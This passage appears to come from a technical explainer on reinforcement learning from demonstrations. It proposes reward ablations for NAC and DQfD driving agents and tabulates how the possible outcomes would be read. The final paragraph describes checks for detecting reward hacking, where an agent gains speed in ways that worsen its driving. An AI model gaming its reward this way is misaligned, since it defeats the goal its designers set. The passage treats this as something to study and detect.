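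Training several more agents on the same recording, each with a different reward, would show what squared speed contributed. Every agent would have to be scored with the original reward for driving in the lane, because a total of zeros or random numbers doesn't measure how well an agent drives. The rewards below assume an average squared speed of 400 and a top speed of 30 metres per second.

| Reward in the recording | If NAC drives as well as before | If DQfD still drives badly |
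|---|---|---|
| 0 at every step | It can learn to drive this well without a reward | Its problem does not come from squared speed |
| 400 at every step | It does not need differences between rewards | Large values alone can cause the problem |
| The squared speeds, shuffled between steps | It does not need rewards that match the driving | Large, widely spread numbers can cause the problem |
| 900 minus squared speed | The recording outweighs a reward for driving slowly | The size or the reversal could be the cause |

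If NAC drives better with squared speed than with zeros, the reward contributed something, and comparing the squared-speed run with the run at 400 would show whether the differences between rewards mattered. Beating behaviour cloning would not be enough to show this, because agents trained with wrong rewards often beat it too in Li's Hopper tests. A method could fail with shuffled rewards because shuffling also adds noise to the targets.

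To reverse the reward for NAC, it is better to subtract squared speed from 900 than to change its sign. Changing the sign would turn a reward of 400 into −400. The first target would then be about −399.8, so the update would lower NAC's estimate for the recorded action. NAC might fail only because its estimates started at zero, regardless of how much it could have learned from the recording.

Laidlaw's definition suggests two further checks that need no extra training. A researcher could calculate how closely squared speed and the original reward agree over the recorded steps, and compare the squared-speed agent with the recorded driver on the original reward. If the two rewards agree closely but the agent scores below the driver, the agent has probably found a way to gain speed that makes its driving worse.
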